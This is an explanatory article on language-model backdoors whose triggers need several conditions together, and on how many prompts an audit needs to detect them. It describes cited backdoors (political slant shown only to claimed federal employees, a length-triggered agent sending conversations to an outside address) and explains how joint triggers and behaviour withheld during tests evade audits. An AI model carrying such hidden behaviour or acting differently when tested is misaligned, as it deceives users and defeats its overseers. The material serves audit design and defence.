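# Backdoors that need several trigger conditions, and the statistical power of audits to find them

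## Backdoors, triggers and the statistics of an audit

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone has placed there and that appears only when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. The trigger may be a string of odd characters, a date, a subject, or something the user mentions about themselves. An audit is a set of tests run on a finished model to find out whether it has a backdoor.

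In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoored model to test a detection method. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters, a left-leaning slant in favour of redistribution. The slant appears only when a prompt both claims that the user works for the federal government, for example at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position. If only one of these conditions is met, the model answers normally. This setup imitates a threat they consider realistic, in which a model reveals its slant only to people who are worth persuading and unlikely to expose it.

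One condition of this trigger is the claim to hold a federal post, and another is the request for a policy position. A condition is any feature of the input or setting that an auditor can test separately, such as a word, a date, a user's role or a topic. A trigger that needs two or more conditions together is a joint trigger.

When every condition holds, the behaviour appears with probability r, the firing rate, which may be below 1. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme and harmful acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would favour that politician. At each size, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met these conditions. A simpler backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained for comparison, fired almost 100% of the time. A condition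 can also hold to a greater or lesser degree. Another model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained responds to racist prompts with sexist content, and does so more often when the prompt is more strongly racist.

Backdoors are a concern in 2026 because they are easy to install and ordinary testing can miss them. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that around 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data are enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker may not need access to the training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes a backdoor that the researchers added by editing a model's stored weights, without retraining. In one example, a change of date could prompt an AI agent to run an attacker's code during a routine task, although the agent behaved normally in standard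 safety evaluations. Microsoft has demonstrated the technique but has not seen threat actors use it.

### What the auditor can see and what the auditor knows

In a black-box audit, the auditor can examine only the model's outputs. A white-box audit also gives access to the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Which kind is possible depends mostly on who holds the model files. A company that rents a model through an API can run only a black-box audit, so it can't use, for example, the trigger scanner that Microsoft released in 2026, which needs those files.

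Researchers disagree more about what an auditor can be assumed to know. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) assumes an auditor who has no poisoned examples, does not know the trigger and has no reason to suspect a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argue that such an audit cannot succeed, and that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. Their main reason is that ordinary models have many conditional behaviours, so an auditor who flagged every large change with a precise trigger would flag every model. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text makes the model answer in Spanish, which is such a change but is not malicious.

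This is probably too strong as a claim about all audits. Haselhorst and colleagues gave their white-box method no description of the trigger or the behaviour, and it still ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance. The argument is stronger for black-box audits, because someone has to read and mark the answers. The auditor can't count hits without some idea of what a hit is, such as a political slant, a dangerous instruction or an unexplained refusal.

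### A clean model as the null hypothesis

Once the auditor can count hits, the audit becomes a hypothesis test, a procedure for deciding between two explanations of how some data arose. The null hypothesis is that the model is clean, and the alternative is that it has the backdoor. Researchers have used this framing for years, and it appears in the title of *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) applies such a test to classifiers. Its null hypothesis is that nobody has attacked the classifier. The detector computes a statistic for every ordered pair of classes, estimates the distribution of those statistics when there is no attack, and checks whether the largest one is very unlikely under that distribution. The cut-off for "very unlikely" sets how often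 the detector will flag a clean classifier.

For a language model, the statistic can simply be the number of slanted answers in a batch. The number an auditor should expect from a clean model depends on the baseline rate, b, which is how often a clean model gives slanted answers.

*RAB* (2020), a paper on provable defences against backdoors, gives the standard definitions of the two errors the test can make. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. In an audit, that means flagging a clean model, and its probability is the false-positive rate. A type II error is accepting the null hypothesis when it is false, so that a backdoored model passes. Power is the probability that the audit flags a model that has the backdoor, which equals one minus the probability of a type II error.

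Suppose an auditor has guessed both conditions of the federal-employee trigger and writes prompts that satisfy them. Let the firing rate be 70%, and let 5% of a clean model's answers to the same prompts look slanted. The auditor has to choose how many prompts to send and how many slanted answers to require before flagging the model. The binomial distribution gives the consequences:

| Prompts sent | Slanted answers needed to flag | False-positive rate | Power |
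|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or more | 14.3% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 2 or more | 0.7% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 2 or more | 2.3% | 96.9% |

With three prompts, the auditor must choose between a lenient rule that flags one clean model in seven and a strict rule that misses more than a fifth of the backdoored ones. Two more prompts nearly remove this problem. At a fixed number of prompts, a stricter rule always reduces power, but adding prompts can restore it.

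Five prompts are enough here only because 70% and 5% are so far apart. The number needed rises steeply as the two rates get closer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models being compared, at 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

Auditors also have to measure the baseline rate, since guesses about it can be badly wrong. Lamerton and Roger ran an automated auditing agent called Petri on their models and told it both the politician and the activation condition. By their own reading of the transcripts, the smallest trained model showed the disloyal behaviour in 40% of 20 audits, but the rate for the same model before any such training was 70%. The prompts were leading enough to draw the behaviour out of a model with no backdoor, so without the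 baseline, the 40% could be mistaken for a detection.

### How many prompts it takes to see the behaviour once

The arithmetic is simplest when a clean model practically never shows the behaviour, so that a single hit settles the matter. Let p be the probability that the behaviour appears on any one test prompt. The probability that it fails to appear on one prompt is 1 − p, and the probability that it fails to appear on any of n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of at least one hit needs that quantity to be no more than 0.05:

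(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, so that dividing by it turns the inequality round, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. The approximation is safe because it overestimates n, and the error is very small when p is below 0.1.

| Probability per prompt (p) | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of a hit | 3/p |
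|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 30,000 |

If each prompt independently elicits the behaviour with probability p, an auditor who wants a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, rather than 95%, needs about 4.6/p prompts instead of 3/p. An audit of only 1/p prompts produces one hit on average, but for small p it misses the behaviour about 37% of the time.

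The firing rate, r, is a property of the model once every condition holds, whereas p also depends on which prompts the auditor sends. If hits come only from prompts that meet every condition, p is the share of such prompts multiplied by r. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 of ordinary traffic both claims a federal post and asks for a policy position, and r is 0.7. Then p is 0.00007, and an auditor who samples ordinary traffic needs about 42,800 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one slanted answer. An auditor who knows both conditions and writes them into every prompt needs three prompts to reach the same chance.

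### The rule of three

Most audits end with no hits, and the same formula then gives an upper bound on the hit rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that m prompts produce no hits is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is about 3/m. Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/m.

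This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medicine has relied on it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

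Kaur applies the rule to tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test set in Kaur's review, the bound falls to 0.14%. These bounds are useful for common behaviour but weak for rare behaviour. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a test of 520 prompts will produce no harmful answers 59.4% of the time.

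The 95% describes the audit procedure, not the probability that the model is clean. Calculating that probability also requires a judgement of how likely a backdoor was before the audit began.

### Independent prompts from a stated distribution

Both formulas assume that the auditor draws prompts independently from a distribution that the auditor can state. Prompts in real test sets are often not independent, because their writers start from a few templates and produce many paraphrases, and a model that answers one paraphrase normally will tend to answer the others normally too. Kaur uses a correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (s − 1)ρ, where s is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as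 274 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but clustering makes a clean run more likely whatever the true rate.

Repeated sampling has the same effect. For each of their fixed black-box techniques, at each level of auditor knowledge, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts and sampled three answers to each. They confirmed no hits on the untrained models. If the 30 answers count as independent, zero hits puts an upper bound of 9.5% on the baseline rate for one such batch. If the three answers to a prompt always agree, there are only ten independent results, and the bound is 26%. The problem is worse when an auditor adapts prompts as the conversation goes on. Kaur counts a hundred probes from an expert as one trial if each is shaped by the last reply.

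The stated distribution matters even more for backdoors, because the bound covers only the kind of prompt that the auditor drew. Kaur argues that a clean test places no limit on harm in use if the harm is confined to a region that test prompts almost never reach and real use reaches nearly all the time. A backdoor is such a region, and its maker chooses where to put it. Ten thousand clean answers to ordinary chat prompts put an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of slanted answers to such prompts. But if none of those prompts came from someone who claimed a federal post, the model could still slant its answer every time a federal employee asked about policy.

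## What it means for a trigger to need several conditions

The federal-employee backdoor combines its two conditions with a logical AND, and a joint trigger of order k does the same with k conditions. When all k hold, the behaviour appears at the firing rate, r. When only some hold, it appears at the partial firing rate, e, which is well below r. When none holds, only the baseline rate, b, remains. With two conditions there are four cases:

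| User claims a federal post | Prompt asks for a policy position | Probability of a slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | b |
| Yes | No | e |
| No | Yes | e |
| Yes | Yes | r |

Every condition in a trigger has to be necessary. If an auditor can drop one and the rate stays at r, that condition is not part of the trigger, even if the attacker intended it to be.

A single-condition test moves prompts from the first row to the second or the third. In a perfect joint trigger, e equals b, so all three rows have the same rate and the test finds no change, however many prompts the auditor sends. If e is higher than b, the size of the difference determines how many prompts the auditor needs to detect it.

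With k conditions, the table has 2ᵏ rows. Some but not all of the conditions hold in 2ᵏ − 2 of them, which is 6 partial rows for three conditions and 30 for five. The rate can differ between partial rows, so using a single value of e for all of them is a simplification.

### Language models with joint triggers

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, present theirs as the first backdoor of this kind in a large language model. One key word has to appear in the instruction, which describes the task, and another in the input, which holds the text that the model has to work on. In one experiment the task was to sort short messages into six emotions, and the hidden behaviour was to answer "joy" whatever the message said. Some of the results for two sizes of the LLaMA model were:

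| Model | Both words in place | Instruction word only | Input word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, clean | 16.50% | 2.29% | 2.41% |
| LLaMA-7B, backdoored | 100% | 1.30% | 1.70% |
| LLaMA-30B, clean | 16.07% | 1.66% | 1.78% |
| LLaMA-30B, backdoored, version 1 | 50.77% | 0.55% | 39.38% |
| LLaMA-30B, backdoored, version 2 | 100% | 1.19% | 0.36% |

The column for both words includes all the test messages, even the messages that really are joyful, which is why the clean models reach 16%. The other two columns leave out those joyful messages.

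The backdoor in LLaMA-7B is very close to a perfect AND. With only one trigger word present, the model answered "joy" slightly less often than the clean model did, so an auditor looking for an increase would have found none.

Version 1 of LLaMA-30B, by contrast, in effect has a single-condition trigger, because the instruction word added almost nothing. If about 16% of the messages are joyful, as the clean model's answers suggest, and the backdoored model labels those correctly, both words together produced a false "joy" in a little over 40% of the remaining messages, and the input word alone did so in 39%. Testing the input word alone would expose the backdoor quickly, but testing the instruction word alone would find nothing. In one version of GPT-J-6B, the instruction word partly worked on its own, with a rate of 32.94%, compared with 81.50% for both words.

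The position of the words also mattered. When Huang and colleagues put both words in the same part of the prompt, or swapped their places, the backdoored LLaMA-7B answered "joy" to at most 2.06% of the prompts, compared with up to 2.97% for the clean model. The trigger therefore requires one specific word in the instruction and another in the input, and an auditor who tried the right words in the wrong places would miss the backdoor. In another experiment, on questions about pictures, the trigger was a word in the question together with a red patch on the picture. One backdoored model gave the hidden answer 95.70% of the time with both, 6.00% with the word alone and almost never with the patch alone.

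In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models with a trigger that depends on both wording and length. The input must start with "cf" and reach a certain number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. In the first version they trained, "cf" was the stronger signal, and the behaviour began to appear in inputs that were still too short. In a second version, short inputs that started with "cf" produced the target answer about as often as in a clean model, and longer ones produced it reliably. Wen and colleagues plot these results as a curve without giving exact rates.

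A rate close to a clean model's can still be far from zero. In a related test, the trigger was length alone and the task was to sort news stories into four topics. A clean model gave the target answer for 25% of the inputs because the target was one of the four topics.

### Rules that resemble a joint trigger

A joint trigger fires only in the last row of the truth table. Other rules with two conditions, A and B, fire in different rows:

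| A holds | B holds | A or B | A and not B | Odd number (parity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | – | – |
| Yes | No | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| No | Yes | Fires | – | Fires |
| Yes | Yes | Fires | – | – |

If either of two conditions is enough to activate a backdoor, the model has two separate triggers. An auditor can find each one without the other, and finding either exposes the model, so extra triggers of this kind make the auditor's work easier. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put three such triggers, each a pair of names, into one model with about three billion parameters. Each pair produced the wrong label in 88% to 91% of cases, compared with 21% for a pair of names that was not a trigger.

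An attack's name can wrongly suggest that it needs several conditions. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (Hou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack whose two triggers are a particular sentence structure and the subjunctive mood, as in "if I were to do it". Hou and colleagues write that either one activates the backdoor. The subjunctive alone produced the target answer in roughly 87% to 98% of test sentences, depending on the model and the task, and the two together did so in 96.5% to 100%. If the backdoor had needed both, the subjunctive alone would have produced the target answer at close to the baseline rate.

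Rules can also mix the two forms, as in "A and B, or C and D". The auditor then needs to satisfy only one pair.

A phrase is also formally an AND condition, since all its words have to be present. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model with only "James Bond" as the trigger. The full phrase produced the wrong label 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. The rate was 74.28% with one other word between the names and 43.72% with twenty, hardly more than for "James" alone. Both names were still in the prompt, so the model had learned something closer to a string than to a pair of separate words.

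An auditor would normally test "James Bond" as one string and so count it as one condition, but it would count as two if the auditor's list of candidates contained only single words. The order of a trigger therefore depends on the list. Likewise, an auditor who thought of a federal employee asking about policy could test that whole trigger with one kind of prompt. But a list of whole situations is far longer than a list of their parts.

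Some rules require a feature to be absent, as in "the user asks for code, and this is not a test". The absence counts as a condition, so this rule is still an AND of order two. How hard such a rule is to find depends on how often the absence holds in the auditor's prompts. Most features are missing from most prompts, so a rule that adds "and the user does not mention Portugal" is no harder to find than the same rule without it. "Not in a test" is a much bigger problem for the auditor because it holds in nearly all real use but, if the model can recognise tests reliably, fails in every prompt the auditor sends. Adding more candidate conditions will not help until the tests look like real use.

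Wen and colleagues tested a milder rule of this sort, in which the input's length has to fall between two limits. The backdoor fired more than 96% of the time in each model they tested. An auditor who tried only short inputs and very long ones would have missed the range between the limits.

A parity rule fires when an odd number of its conditions hold. With two conditions, A and B, a single-condition test finds the rule easily as long as the ordinary prompts contain neither. But if half of the prompts already contain B, adding A switches the behaviour on in the prompts without B and off in those with it, so the average rate stays the same. This is why tests that vary many conditions at once miss parity rules. These rules matter here mainly as a worst case.

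### Conditions spread over a conversation

The conditions of a joint trigger can appear in different messages. Sivapiromrat and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Tong and colleagues spread triggers across the turns of a dialogue. If the trigger requires A in one turn and B in a later one, the rule is still an AND, but an audit made up of single questions will never satisfy it.

The order of the turns can matter too. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a report on backdoors in chips, distinguishes triggers that need several conditions together from triggers that need a pattern in a set order. It also describes triggers that wait for a set number of runs. A set order adds a requirement to the AND. Four conditions can arrive in 24 orders, and perhaps only one triggers the backdoor, so an auditor who has found all four conditions could still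 fail to trigger it.

A trigger that takes many turns to fire may still have only one condition. Wen and colleagues trained a model to use an email tool to send the user's conversation to an outside address once the conversation was long enough. The model attempted this in 1% of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of 46 conversations of 500 to 700 tokens, and 78.1% of 32 longer ones. Because the last group is small, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 61% to 89%. Length is the only condition, so an auditor can test the trigger by starting from a long transcript instead of holding a real conversation.

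### Hard cases for the definition

A condition that is nearly always true adds little to the order of a trigger. Suppose a backdoor requires the user to claim a federal post and write in English, and fires 70% of the time when both conditions are met. If 95% of an auditor's prompts are in English, adding the federal post to them produces the behaviour about two-thirds of the time, so the trigger effectively has one condition. It has two for an auditor who tests only in Japanese, and testing the federal post alone will probably fail. The number of conditions that the test prompts lack is therefore what matters in an audit. This number can be larger in testing than in use, for example when a trigger requires a long conversation and real conversations are long but test prompts are short.

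Two conditions that almost always occur together behave like one. Suppose each occurs in 1% of ordinary prompts and the firing rate is again 70%. If they are independent, one prompt in 10,000 contains both, and an auditor sampling ordinary traffic needs the 42,800 prompts calculated earlier. The auditor needs only 427 prompts for the same chance of seeing the backdoor fire if the conditions always occur together, because one prompt in 100 then contains both.

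The drawback is that the auditor can't tell which of the two conditions matters. Hou and colleagues chose their two features because they fit together naturally. A sentence in the subjunctive often begins with an "if" clause, and the sentence structure they chose also begins with one. Some of the sentences they used to test the subjunctive alone may therefore have had that structure too, in which case the two features together caused part of the high rate. To find out, an auditor would need sentences with each feature alone, and these can be awkward to write.

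Some conditions only change how often the behaviour appears. If A alone produces it 40% of the time and A with B produces it 70% of the time, A is the trigger, and B strengthens it without being necessary. Many measured backdoors are less clear-cut. In the "James Bond" model, the wrong label appeared about 20% of the time without any trigger. "James" added 23 percentage points, "Bond" added 21, and the full phrase added 67, which is 23 points more than the two separate effects combined. The words work jointly, but each also has its own effect, which a single-condition test can detect. Whether to call this a joint trigger is largely a matter of preference, but what matters for the audit is how far e lies above b.

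A condition with a stated threshold can also take effect gradually. In another of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the model was supposed to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) once the input reached 64 tokens. It already did so in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, but reached 100% only at 67. An auditor testing whether length matters should compare inputs well below a suspected threshold with inputs well above it, since the rates just on either side may differ very little.

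### Conditions that the auditor cannot set

An auditor can set any condition that reaches the model through its input, such as words, topics, the length of the input and earlier turns of the conversation. This includes facts about the user, such as their job, because the model can react only to signs of them in the text. The auditor can also set the date if the model reads it from the prompt. Real use is harder to imitate, since the auditor may not know which signs of it the model relies on.

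Other conditions lie outside the model that the auditor receives. In recent experiments with image classifiers, the second condition was a later customisation step in *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and the chip that the model ran on in *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025). No prompt can supply such a condition. While it is missing, the trigger is incomplete in every test, and if e equals b, the model's outputs cannot reveal the backdoor at any sample size.

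The remedy is to test the system as people will use it, after any customisation and on the hardware that will run it. The missing condition then holds for every prompt, so the auditor has one fewer condition to look for. This is often impractical for an open model, because thousands of users may customise it in different ways after the audit, and an audit of the original file doesn't cover those versions.

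## The power of testing one condition at a time

A single-condition test adds one candidate condition, A, to a batch of ordinary prompts and checks whether the hidden behaviour becomes more frequent. If the backdoor activates only when both A and B are present, and none of the prompts contains B, the backdoored model answers every prompt just as a clean model would.

### Why more prompts do not help

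Any audit rule turns a list of answers into a decision to flag the model or pass it. Write a for one possible list of answers, and D(a) for the probability that the rule flags the model after that list. D(a) is usually 0 or 1, but it can lie in between if the auditor settles close calls at random. Summing over all possible lists gives

power = Σ P(a | backdoored) × D(a)

false-positive rate = Σ P(a | clean) × D(a).

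No prompt completes the trigger, so P(a | backdoored) equals P(a | clean) for every list, and the two sums are the same. The audit's power therefore equals its false-positive rate, however many prompts it uses. This also holds if the auditor chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers, as long as B never appears. The first answer has the same distribution for both models, so the auditor's choice of a second prompt does too, and the same reasoning applies to every later answer and prompt.

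Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) state the same result in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* for a different audit, which tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. If that exposure has no effect on the model's answers, the probabilities of a type I and a type II error add up to 1 for every possible test.

The earlier audit of the federal-employee backdoor had 96.9% power and a 2.3% false-positive rate when all five prompts met both conditions. If the prompts claim a federal post but never ask for a policy position, and 5% of a clean model's answers still look slanted, the power drops to 2.3%. This equals the false-positive rate, so the audit is no better than flagging 2.3% of models at random.

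Alpay and Sarıoglu (2026), in *Auditing Combinatorial Randomness from Finite Transcripts*, measured a similar effect in simulated lotteries that draw five numbers from 50. They rigged 4% of the draws to return one of ten fixed blocks of five numbers. Each number still came up equally often, so a test of single-number frequencies with a 5% false-positive rate flagged the rigged lottery only 5.1% of the time after 1,956 draws. A test for pairs that came up together too often flagged it 63.8% of the time, and 99.9% of the time after 5,000 draws, while the single-number test stayed near 5%. A better test can find the suspicious pairs in the lottery because they are already in the data, but reanalysing the answers can't help a backdoor auditor if no prompt contains both A and B.

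The assumption that the answers match is only approximately true of real models. Lamerton and Roger penalised their models during training for departing from the original model on ordinary conversations. The remaining difference in next-token predictions averaged less than 0.006 nats per token, where zero means identical. An auditor who had the original model might detect a gap that small with enough data, but harmless fine-tuning also shifts a model's predictions, so the gap would not indicate a backdoor. If one condition alone makes the behaviour slightly rarer, as in Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B, a test for an increase has less power than its false-positive rate.

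A high detection rate is also uninformative when the false-positive rate is about as high. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that inserts vulnerabilities when it infers that it is part of a multi-agent system. An auditor read 36 unlabelled outputs and judged whether the model had a hidden conditional policy. It answered yes in all 10 runs on the backdoored model and in 9 of 10 on a clean one, so the answer carried almost no information. When asked to name the trigger instead, the auditor identified the multi-agent setting in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. The auditor could compare single-agent and multi-agent outputs because the sample included both. A single-condition test whose prompts all lack B does not allow this comparison.

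### When the missing condition appears by chance

Ordinary prompts have many features that the auditor did not choose, and B may be one of them. Let q be its background frequency, the share of test prompts that contain B anyway. Suppose for now that A alone does nothing and that a clean model never shows the behaviour. A prompt with A then produces a hit only if B happens to be present and the backdoor fires, so

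p = rq, and n ≈ 3/(rq).

With r = 0.7 and q = 1%, p is 0.007, so the auditor needs 427 prompts for 95% power, fewer than the 520 in AdvBench.

If the trigger has a third condition, C, that also occurs in 1% of prompts, independently of B, then p = rq² = 0.00007 and the auditor needs about 42,800 prompts. For a trigger of order k, with one condition set and the others left to chance, p = rq^(k−1). At a background frequency of 1%, each further condition multiplies the number of prompts by 100, so a fourth would require about 4.3 million.

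Setting A helps because it removes one of the factors in q. If A also occurs in 1% of ordinary prompts, setting it cuts the number of prompts needed for the two-condition trigger from 42,800 to 427. But the auditor does not know which candidate is A. Testing a list of 100 candidates with 427 prompts each takes 42,700 prompts, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

### When one condition sometimes works alone

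If A alone produces the behaviour at a partial firing rate e, the auditor does not need B, and about 3/e prompts are enough. At e = 2%, that is 150 prompts. Lamerton and Roger's three main models showed the behaviour in 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations that lacked the activation condition. At those rates, an auditor would need 120 to 200 prompts if a clean model never showed it.

When both routes are open, the hit rate is

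p = qr + (1 − q)e.

With q = 1%, r = 0.7 and e = 2%, p is 2.68% and the auditor needs 111 prompts. At these values of q and r, partial firing contributes more to p than chance appearances of B once e exceeds about 0.7%. A backdoor that fires even occasionally on a partial trigger is therefore much easier to find than one that never does, provided the auditor can tell these firings from noise.

That proviso matters at rates this low. Lamerton and Roger used an AI model to judge whether each conversation showed the behaviour. They checked 50 of its judgements by hand and found five errors, all false positives. Some of the apparent partial firing may therefore be grading error, which would also appear in tests of a clean model.

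### When a clean model also produces hits

Suppose 1% of a clean model's answers count as hits, either because the model does give such answers or because the grader makes mistakes. A clean model then produces about four hits on a batch of 427 prompts, so a single hit is no longer enough to show a backdoor. The auditor has to compare two groups of prompts, or arms, one with A and one without.

B can appear in either arm. The hit rate is qr + (1 − q)e with A and qe + (1 − q)b without it, so the difference is

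q(r − e) + (1 − q)(e − b).

If neither condition has an effect alone, e equals b and the difference shrinks to q(r − b). With r = 0.7, q = 1% and b = 1%, the difference is 0.69 percentage points, so the auditor has to distinguish a rate of about 1.7% from a rate of 1%.

The standard formula for the number of prompts in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the hit rates with and without A. The terms in square brackets are the variances of a single answer in each arm. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the false-positive rate and the power that the auditor wants. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power, both are 1.645. The arithmetic is then:

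- (1.645 + 1.645)² = 10.82
- 0.017 × 0.983 + 0.010 × 0.990 = 0.02661
- (0.017 − 0.010)² = 0.000049
- n = 10.82 × 0.02661 / 0.000049 ≈ 5,900 prompts per arm

The unrounded rate of 1.69% gives about 6,000 prompts. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, has a version of the formula that averages the two rates in one term, which changes the result here by only a few prompts. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for much larger effects. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing* calculates that 229 patients per group are enough to detect a fall from 30% to 20% with 80% power.

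A baseline rate also makes the number of prompts needed grow faster as q falls. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the general rule that halving an effect quadruples the sample. In the audit, halving q to 0.5% raises the number of prompts per arm to about 20,500. This is three and a half times as many, rather than four, because the variance also falls a little. Without a baseline rate, halving q only doubles the number. Adding a third condition at 1% makes the difference so small that the auditor needs about 45 million prompts per arm, compared with 42,800 in total when clean models never produce a hit.

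A better statistical test cannot recover most of this lost power. Shihab and colleagues derive an upper limit on the power of any test when only some of the items carry a signal and the tester doesn't know which. Those items are benchmark questions that the model saw in training in their case, and prompts that happen to contain the missing conditions here. If B and C are both missing and occur together in one prompt in 10,000, then with 5,900 prompts and a 5% false-positive rate, no test based on which answers are hits can have more than 7.7% power, even if the auditor knows the baseline rate exactly.

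The table collects the cases, with A set in every test prompt and r = 0.7 throughout.

| Other conditions | A alone fires | Clean model's rate | Rate with A set | Prompts for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in every prompt | No | 0 | 70% | 3 |
| B never present | No | Any | Same as clean | No number is enough |
| B in 1% of prompts | No | 0 | 0.7% | 427 |
| B and C each in 1%, independently | No | 0 | 0.007% | 42,800 |
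| B never present | 2% | 0 | 2% | 149 |
| B never present | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3,200 per arm |
| B in 1% of prompts | No | 1% | 1.7% | 5,900 per arm |
| B and C each in 1%, independently | No | 1% | 1.007% | 45 million per arm |

In the rows with a baseline rate of zero, one hit is enough to flag the model, and the false-positive rate is zero. The "per arm" rows use a 5% false-positive rate.

### Planning the comparison

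The auditor can make the comparison with fewer prompts in two ways. If earlier tests have measured the baseline rate precisely, the auditor can skip the second arm and send only about 2,900 prompts, all with A. Otherwise, the auditor can send each prompt twice, once with A and once without. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this pairing for comparing two models, because some questions are hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. In an audit, the effect of prompts that draw slanted answers even from a clean model would cancel in the same way. If the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.3, the auditor needs about 4,200 pairs instead of 5,900 prompts per arm. Pairing also guarantees that B is equally common in both arms.

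The auditor does not know q or e, and so cannot calculate any of these numbers in advance. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, describe the same difficulty in audits of privacy software, where analysts often respond by taking far more samples than they need. Checking for significance after every new answer and stopping at the first positive result raises the false-positive rate. In the paper's simulation, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, rerun after each observation, had raised a false alarm about 24% of the time by the 200th. With no limit on the number of observations, a false alarm is certain. An auditor who works this way will eventually flag the backdoored model even if B never appears, but would also eventually flag a clean model. Sequential tests that correct for the repeated checks avoid this problem.

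Testing many candidates also raises the number of false alarms. With 100 candidates and a 5% false-positive rate for each, tests of a clean model will produce about five false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor can test each candidate at 0.05%. This raises z₁ from 1.645 to 3.29 and the number of prompts needed per arm from 5,900 to about 13,200.

The formula also uses a normal approximation, which is poor when hits are few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the comparison above, the auditor expects about 59 hits in one arm and 100 in the other, so the approximation is reasonable. With 100 prompts per arm, the auditor would expect one or two hits in each and should use exact binomial probabilities. Shihab and colleagues tested small sample sizes that a similar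 formula had recommended. The formula failed in all nine cases, and they replaced it with a simulation of the actual test.

### Varied prompts and repeated answers

All of these figures assume that every answer comes from a fresh prompt. Sampling many answers to one prompt is easier than writing many prompts, but if the prompt lacks B, every answer to it lacks B too. If the auditor sends N prompts and samples K answers to each, the chance of at least one hit is

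1 − [1 − q(1 − (1 − r)^K)]^N.

For r = 0.7, q = 1% and a budget of 430 answers, this gives:

| Answers per prompt | Different prompts | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 95% |
| 2 | 215 | 86% |
| 5 | 86 | 58% |
| 10 | 43 | 35% |
| 430 | 1 | 1% |

A second answer is useful only if the prompt contains B and the first answer missed. Two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of r(1 − q)/(1 − rq), which is 0.70 here and always close to r when q is small. Repeated answers are therefore much more redundant here than the clustered prompts in Kaur's example, which used a correlation of 0.1. For this reason, Shihab and colleagues count all answers to one item as a single outcome.

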